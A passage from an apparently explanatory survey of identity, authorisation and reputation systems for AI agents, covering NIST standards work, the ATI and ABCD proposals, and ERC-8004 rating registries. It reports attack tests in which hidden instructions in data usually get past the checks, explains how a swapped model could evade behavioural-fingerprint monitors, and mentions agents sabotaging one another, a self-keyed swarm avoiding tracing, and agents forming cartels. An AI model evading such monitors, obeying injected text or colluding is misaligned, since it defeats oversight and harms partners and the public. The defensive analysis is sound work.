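| Signed A2A card | Whoever holds the publisher's key | Only what the publisher declares | While the publisher keeps its key | No |

### How far the standards have come

Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE and OAuth together in production, along with a newer internet standard still in draft. They consider proof of identity the most mature part of the field and permission across several agents the least mature. In April 2026, the security section of the IETF's most comprehensive draft for agents still read "TODO Security".

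The US standards agency NIST began in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It considers SPIFFE, OAuth and four other standards for agents inside companies. It leaves "external agents from untrusted sources" for a possible later stage, although these are the agents a stranger most needs to check. Elsewhere, NIST explains that a company has little control over the identity of a customer's agent, and may mistake the agent for the customer if the two share a password.

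The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's announcement of a NIST session on 10 November. NIST now plans a project to demonstrate the standards in use. The project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"), offers a summary of the responses and still invites comments.

### One request between two organisations

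*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026), a proposal from California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, shows how these pieces could fit together. Nguyen and Husain simulated eight organisations whose agents handle student records. Suppose an agent at university A needs a record from university B. The two universities have exchanged the public keys of their certificate authorities, the offices that certify their agents.

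1. A's authority issues the agent a certificate with its identifier (a hash of its public key), its organisation, its role and an expiry date. In the software that Nguyen and Husain have released, the credential can also list the approved model and tools and a hash of the approved system prompt.
2. The agent signs its request and attaches the certificate. If its credential lists an approved configuration, the computer it runs on adds a signed report of what is running now.
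3. B's software checks the signature, the expiry date and whether A's authority issued the certificate for one of A's own agents. It also checks that B hasn't revoked its trust in A, and compares the report with the approved configuration. If anything fails, B refuses the request before any of its models reads it.
4. B's front-desk agent passes the job to the registrar's agent. B's software keeps track of where the request began, and lets it read B's records but not change them.
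5. B logs each permitted action with the agent's identifier, the model, the time and a hash of the details. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so later edits show. Deleting the newest entries leaves no trace, because nothing records how long the log should be.

Nguyen and Husain tried 14 attacks on five models. Across the 11 attacks they ran in every setting, the share stopped rose from 40% without checks to 80% with them.

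| Attack | Stopped without checks | Stopped with checks |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider without a key asks for a record | 20% | 100% |
| Somebody swaps in another model | 0% | 100% |
| Somebody replaces the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| One organisation tells another to change its records | 15% | 71% |
| Somebody hides instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |
| One request combines private data from two offices | 31% | 32% |

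The checks work against impostors and altered agents. They do almost nothing when a genuine agent reads malicious text, because its key, model and prompt are still correct. Combining data from two offices is sometimes legitimate, so ATI only flags it for review. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, and ordinary tasks succeeded about as often as before.

Most of the agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so newer models might resist more attacks unaided. The whole simulation ran as one program, and the results don't come from the released software, so nobody has measured how well one organisation can verify another's model over a network. That check relies on a report from the other organisation's computer, which someone who controls the computer can fake. ATI does not yet include the protected hardware that would make this harder.

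Delegation also gets harder with each additional agent. Suppose a user lets an agent search for flights and spend up to $500. If it hires a second agent to compare prices, it should pass on permission to search but not to spend, and the second agent should pass on no more than it received. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that can prove which person authorised an action taken three or four agents down the chain. ATI avoids the problem in the simulation because a single program has access to every step.

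### Behavioral fingerprints

A report of which model an agent is running can be false, so Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose checking it against the agent's behavior. Their ABCD framework, described in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, combines an algorithmic fingerprint (a hash of the model's weights), a behavioral fingerprint, a cryptographic key and a signed delegation from a human owner.

The behavioral fingerprint consists of measurements such as the agent's response time and the share of requests it refuses. In one example, a trading agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15. The system raises an alarm if the 30-day average moves by more than three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. When the agent starts taking 280 milliseconds, its owner, Alice, gets a warning that somebody may have swapped the model.

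Alice withdraws the agent's permission while a $50,000 trade is pending. Large trades have to wait for 64 blockchain blocks, about 13 minutes. Her withdrawal takes effect after 25 blocks, so the trade fails.

If the new model had responded in 230 milliseconds, the system would not have raised an alarm. A faster model could also pass by waiting before it answers, and a slow network could make an honest agent look suspicious. Ramil and colleagues prove that the system detects a swap if it moves some measurement beyond its limit, but acknowledge that the system misses subtler swaps. They suggest measuring more things. But response times and refusal rates are weak evidence of honesty, so an agent could cheat its partners without changing either. The framework has not been tested in practice.

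A published hash of a model's weights doesn't let outsiders verify which model an agent is running, because they never see the weights and so can't compute the hash themselves. Agents running the same model also share the same hash, so it can't distinguish one from another.

### Public ratings

Other developers want to record how agents behave, in registries on public blockchains that no single company controls. The best-known proposal, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), is a draft standard for Ethereum with separate registries for identities, ratings and independent checks of an agent's work. Its contracts have been live since 29 January 2026.

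By 13 May, the registries on three blockchains held more than 170,000 agents and 150,000 ratings. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that only 3% to 15% of the agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description with at least one service that others could contact. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

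Almost half of the ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum came from bulk registrations, the largest of which created 182 agents at once. This suggests that blockchain fees do not make mass registration too expensive for attackers, contrary to what Ramil and colleagues expect.

The ratings are even easier to fake. In the August 2025 draft, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. In the deployed version, anyone except the agent's owner and operators can post a rating without proving they have dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or task.

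The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, so one rating can move it as far as the rater likes. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, a new rating *v* changes the average to

(*nm* + *v*) / (*n* + 1).

The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9. Since the registry accepts almost any number as a rating, a single rating of −155,000 would bring that average down to about zero. Even if ratings were capped at 100, one perfect score would raise the typical agent's average above 90. Submitting a rating on the cheapest blockchain costs about a quarter of a cent, while the typical agent there had received 70 cents in payments.

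Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as likely Sybils because their first funds came from a common source. These figures may be too high, since unrelated people can get their first funds from the same service. Without these reviewers' ratings, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum would have no ratings left, as would 78% and 87% of those on two other blockchains.

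Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry require evidence of a real transaction, replace the average with a measure that resists extreme values, and make influence more expensive as the stakes rise. *AgentValve* (2026) instead limits the damage fake identities can do. Agents set how much trust they extend to one another, and fake identities that endorse each other can't increase what honest agents have extended to their group. If honest agents will risk $100 in total on a group, it can steal that $100 but can't get more by splitting into a thousand identities.

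### Copies, updates and stolen keys

| | The operator copies the agent | The operator updates the model | Somebody steals the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATI | A copy with the same key passes every check | Partners that check the configuration refuse the agent until its organisation approves the new model | The thief can pose as the agent until its organisation revokes the certificate |
| ABCD | A copy with the same key passes unless it behaves differently | The owner has to register the new hash; an unannounced change shows only if behavior shifts enough | The thief can act within the agent's permissions until the owner withdraws them |
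| ERC-8004 | Any number of copies can work behind one entry, or each can get its own | The old ratings stay with the new model | The thief of the owner's key can redirect payments or transfer the entry along with its ratings |

ERC-8004 entries are transferable tokens, so an owner can also sell one legitimately. A buyer could then cheat partners who trust the ratings the previous owner earned.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) deals with copies of an agent by separating its memory from its authority. Two copies may remember the same things, but when the agent moves to another server or model, the system authorises only one successor to continue under its identity. Any other copy is treated as a replica or a descendant. Outsiders then have to rely on whoever authorises the successor.

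An agent's owner needs to prepare for key theft, because if the owner can announce a new key by signing with the old one, a thief who has the old key can do the same. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) suggests committing to a separate recovery key when the agent is created, so that outsiders can later tell which new key is authorised. It leaves open whether copies that share a key should count as one agent.

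An agent can also change without anyone updating or copying it. *Governable Individuals* (2026) points out that once an agent learns from experience, it is no longer the system that somebody certified. ATI compares the model, the tools and the system prompt, so it does not detect what an agent adds to its memory file. The OpenLife agents sign one another's memories, which would cover the file but not the model that reads it.

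### Reading a partner's code

Game theorists have studied how players can cooperate without names or a shared history by checking what each other will do. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing a move. He called a stable pair of such programs a *program equilibrium*.

Suppose two players play a prisoner's dilemma only once, with the same scores as before. Each submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player scores 3. A player who submits a different program faces defection and scores at most 1, so neither gains by switching alone. The players don't need to meet again or know who the other is.

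Comparing the programs' text is fragile, since one extra space leads to defection. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues replaced the comparison with a proof. Their program cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise.

Two such programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. Let *P* be the statement that both cooperate. If *P* had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, so *P* would be true. The programs can carry out this argument themselves, so they can prove that if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this can also prove *P*. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate.

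The table gives the score of the program on the left against each of the others.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Compares texts | Looks for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Always defects | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compares texts | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Looks for a proof | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The program that looks for a proof never ends up with 0, and it can cooperate with a program written by somebody else.

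A language model's weights are also a file that a partner could in principle read, and two agents could easily compare hashes of their weights and prompts. But a match would show only that the agents are alike, not that they will cooperate. The program that compares texts is safe because its code tells it to cooperate with copies, but two copies of a program that always defects would also match. The three agents on Anthropic's server sabotaged one another even though they were instances of the same model.

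Nobody knows how to prove from a model's weights, which are billions of numbers with no readable rule, what the model will do in every situation. A partner could run the model on sample requests, but the real agent will have read other messages and may have private instructions, and its output is usually partly random. Developers of the strongest models also keep the weights secret. Even if they published them, a partner would still need attestation to prove that the agent was using those weights.

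Agents could instead agree to let a small ordinary program enforce a deal. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma deposits 3 points and gets them back only if it cooperates. Against a cooperator, defecting now brings 5 − 3 = 2 points, while cooperating brings 3. Against a defector, defecting brings 1 − 3 = −2 points, while cooperating brings 0. Cooperating is better either way, and any deposit above 2 points would be enough. Both sides can read the program, and neither has to know anything about the other's model.

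The program has to detect defection. It can easily check whether a payment arrived, but not whether a colleague reviewed code carefully. ATI's rule against changing another organisation's records works similarly, because it blocks the action whatever the agent intends.

### Who else can use these tools

All of this works just as well for agents whose cooperation harms others. Two sellers could form a cartel without exchanging a message if each published a pricing program that charges a high price when the rival's program is identical and undercuts the rival otherwise. A regulator could also read any programs the sellers made public.

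Controlling who gets credentials wouldn't stop a group like the July swarm from recognising its members, because its agents made their own keys. Those keys proved that an agent was the same one as before but not who controlled it, which suits a group that wants to last without being traced. OpenAI could shut down the swarm's message board, but nobody could remove entries from a public blockchain. Outsiders might still remove the files those entries link to.

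Credentials that name the controller make a harmful agent easier to trace and let partners cut off the organisation behind it. But they also expose information about everyone else. Nguyen and Husain warn that certificates and logs can reveal which organisations deal with one another. According to Ramil and colleagues, published response times could help competitors work out a trading agent's strategy.

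*Zero-knowledge proofs*, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, can hide what a credential contains, but not that an agent presented it, or when and to whom. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis that counted 144 machine identities for every human one in companies, so someone could map an organisation's activity from the pattern of credential checks alone. They found no system that links events well enough for investigators while keeping them unlinked for privacy.

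Strict requirements also shut out honest agents whose operators can't afford to comply. Otsuka and colleagues expect these operators to keep running their agents through unmonitored channels, and suggest requiring strong credentials only for risky actions.

The sealed envelope scheme that Friedman and Resnick proposed for people would be a compromise for agents. A group could permanently exclude an agent that cheated, but nobody could trace it to its operator. If the intermediary that signs the envelopes could also open them, for example on a court order, investigators could identify the operator of a harmful agent. But a thief who broke into the intermediary's records could then identify the operators of all the other agents too.
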